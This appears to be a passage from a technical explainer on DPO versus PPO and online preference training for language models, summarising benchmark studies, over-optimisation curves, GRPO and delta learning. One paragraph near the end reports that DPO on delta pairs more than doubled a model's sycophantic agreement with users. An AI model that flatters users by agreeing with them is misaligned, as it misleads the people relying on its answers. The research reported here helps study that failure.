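Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, controlled the data more tightly. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an open model based on Llama 2, and used five preference datasets. For each dataset, they trained DPO and PPO's reward model on the same pairs, and PPO used the prompts from those pairs. Averaged over categories covering 11 benchmarks, PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO, a small but statistically significant difference.

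PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. It also scored 2.3 higher in safety, but nearly all of that difference came from one dataset, Chatbot Arena's votes, where DPO scored 67.3 and PPO 79.4. Many of the benchmarks have fixed answers, so a language-model judge's preferences cannot account for most of these differences. PPO models were also much more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems, which may explain part of their gain.

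The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of method. Across 14 datasets, the average score after DPO ranged from 51.5 to 61.0.

RLHF can also use a reward model larger than the policy, which ordinary DPO cannot do because the same network serves as both. With UltraFeedback data, DPO scored 61.0, while PPO scored 62.2 with a 13-billion-parameter reward model and 62.8 with a 70-billion-parameter one. For a policy based on Llama 3 8B, DPO scored 64.1, while PPO scored 64.9 with an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 65.8 with the 70-billion-parameter one. These results are relevant to the assumption that the reward model and the policy can express matching rewards.

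The larger reward model was much better than its effect on PPO suggests. When Ivison and colleagues used it to pick the best of 16 responses from the policy before PPO training, average scores on the benchmarks with long answers rose by 10.3 points, compared with 5.8 for the smaller one. Replacing the smaller model with the larger one in PPO raised the overall average by only 0.6 points. Either the KL penalty limited how far the policy could move or training stopped well before the optimum.

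DPO and PPO may change a model in similar ways. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured a model's branching factor, roughly the number of plausible continuations at each token. The factor was 2.35 after supervised fine-tuning, 2.17 after DPO and 2.19 after PPO.

### When more optimisation makes answers worse

In their 2024 summarisation experiment, which varied β and model size, Rafailov and colleagues also looked for over-optimisation under three losses: DPO, IPO and the hinge loss. As β fell and the KL divergence grew, GPT-4's ratings of the summaries generally improved at first and then got worse. They fitted the win rate R with a formula that earlier researchers had found for RLHF:

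R = d(a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. If b is positive, R peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and then falls. The formula had about half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the data support a peak in R but don't favour the formula over that quadratic.

The hump shows that the policies had not learned the true reward. If they had, lowering β could never reduce the optimal policy's average reward, because a weaker penalty only lets the policy increase the same reward further. A falling win rate means that the implicit reward is wrong about the responses the policy now produces, or that GPT-4 disagrees with the people who labelled the data. RLHF produces the same shape, so removing the separate reward model does not remove the problem. The experiment included no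 RLHF runs, so it cannot show which method is affected more.

Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward on preference pairs was clearly related to the win rate, so these usual training statistics were little help in predicting a decline in performance. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence, but performance still declined at high divergences.

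### One optimiser, with and without a reward model

A comparison of DPO with PPO varies both the optimiser and the training data. Swamy and colleagues kept the optimiser fixed by using DPO for both offline and online training. In the offline version, they trained a Pythia model on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. In the online version, they first trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same checkpoint. The policy then generated 25 summaries for each post, and the summaries with the highest and lowest reward model scores formed a new pair for DPO. The number of training steps and all other settings stayed the same.

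In theory, there should be no difference if the two networks can express the same rewards and training reaches the optimum. But the online version's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when the researchers used less human data. A round of online training, with no new human labels, also improved a model already trained with offline DPO. The improvement also appeared in a direct measure of fit to the data plus KL penalty, so bias in GPT-4o's judgments cannot fully explain it.

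The researchers tested several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, which counts against the idea that more samples make optimisation easier. Ordinary reward models predicted held-out human choices better than implicit rewards did, although both had trained on the same data. This fits the researchers' own hypothesis that a reward is easier to learn than the policy that maximises it.

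As the hypothesis predicts, the advantage disappeared in two tests where writing a good response was no harder than judging one. An online round after offline DPO added at most about one percentage point when summaries were only two words long, and nothing when the reward was word overlap with a reference summary.

Another of their experiments suggests that the source of the responses is a second cause. The human comparisons involved summaries from many models. When the researchers instead used summaries from the starting policy, labelled by GPT-4o, online training from that policy lost its large advantage and did only about as well as offline DPO, although summaries were as hard to write as before. A further online round after offline DPO still helped, but it used the DPO model as its new reference policy, so the policy could move further from the original one.

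### How often the responses need refreshing

*DDO-RM* (2026) argues that a fair test of methods that use a reward model should fix the reward model, the prompts and the number of generated responses, and it gives PPO as the natural comparison under those conditions. A study from Meta comes close to this standard with a newer algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO resembles PPO, but instead of using a value function, it generates several responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average.

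In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues started every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained separate models for mathematics, where a program checked the answers, and for general instructions, where a fixed reward model scored them. In offline DPO, the starting model wrote all the responses before training began. In the other versions, the model writing the responses was updated to the latest parameters every few training updates, or after every one in the fully online version. Mathematics scores are percentages of correct answers, and language models judged the last two benchmarks.

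| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Online DPO and GRPO perform about equally well, and both clearly beat offline DPO. The loss seems to matter less than whether the responses come from a recent version of the policy. It need not be the latest version, since a refresh every 100 updates was enough to score 58.9% on Math500. The offline responses came from the starting model and the labels came from the same source throughout, so neither data from another model nor a better reward model can explain the gap. This is the best evidence that much of offline DPO's shortfall comes from poor coverage, meaning that its comparisons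 don't include the kinds of responses the policy now writes.

The comparison remains somewhat uncertain. In some DPO runs the reference policy was updated along with the generator, which weakens the constraint on the policy. The reward model gave long answers higher scores, and responses to general instructions grew longer during online training. AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length, but its judge may share other biases with the reward model. All the runs used the same base model.

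Lanchantin and colleagues found that preferred responses did not become much less likely during online and semi-online training on mathematics, and that adding a term to keep them likely did not help. Likelihood displacement may therefore be less of a problem when the pairs come from the current policy.

Refreshing only the rejected responses has a different effect. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) proves that if the preferred responses are fixed and the current policy writes the rejected ones, DPO is almost the same as supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses. The start of training shows why. Every pair then has a gradient weight of 0.5, so the average gradient of the loss is

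−(β/2) E[ ∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x) ]

The second term averages to zero because the probabilities always sum to 1, so Σ_y π ∇log π = Σ_y ∇π = 0. This leaves only the push towards y_w. Later the weights differ between pairs, so the match is only approximate. Online training of this kind can do little if the preferred responses are poor.

### What open models use DPO for

Recent open models often use both DPO and reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, were trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. The last stage doesn't need human preferences or a learned reward model.

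The *Olmo 3* (2025) report treats DPO mainly as a way to improve a model's abilities, whereas earlier work used it to match human preferences. Its method, delta learning, pairs a response from a strong model with one from a much weaker model. The model being trained learns from the difference in quality, so the pairs can help even when imitating the better response would teach it nothing more.

The derivation shows what such pairs teach. As Pukdee and colleagues showed for pairs from two separate sources, a response's reward is log(π_strong/π_weak). Substituting this into the formula for the optimal policy gives

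π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) [ π_strong(y|x) / π_weak(y|x) ]^(1/β)

RLHF on the same pairs would have the same target. The policy learns to exaggerate whatever distinguishes the strong model from the weak one, whether or not the difference is desirable. If the strong model is five times as likely as the weak one to write a given response, and β is 0.1, the target multiplies that response's relative probability by 5^10, or almost ten million.

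*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO, and that later reinforcement learning did not undo this. The DPO data contained 125,000 delta pairs, in which Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred response and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one, and another 125,000 pairs chosen by a GPT judge. Training on the delta pairs alone produced more sycophancy than training on the judged pairs alone, probably because the larger Qwen model agrees with users more readily than the smaller one.

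*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found that delta pairs underperformed when Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the responses for an existing preference dataset, olmo2-1b-prefmix. In the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), DPO on Olmo 3's data at first made the model less accurate than it had been after supervised fine-tuning, although the same recipe had worked on a conventional model. The Instella-MoE model sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. Switching off the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly across the sub-networks fixed the problem, so the DPO loss did not cause it.

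Developers also place DPO at different points in training. *Thomson* (2026) uses it before reinforcement learning, to give the policy a good start with less compute. *Limite 1B* (2026) applies it early on, in a single pass over about 18,000 pairs, with a β of 5. For responses of 500 tokens, this corresponds to an ordinary β of 0.01, because this version of DPO divides each log-ratio by the length of the response.

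*Apertus 1.5* (2026) applies DPO after reinforcement learning to improve qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness. Its 70-billion-parameter model goes through offline DPO and then online DPO, which uses 16 of the 144 computing nodes only for judging new responses. *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that developers often skip preference training for models that mainly solve checkable problems or act as agents.
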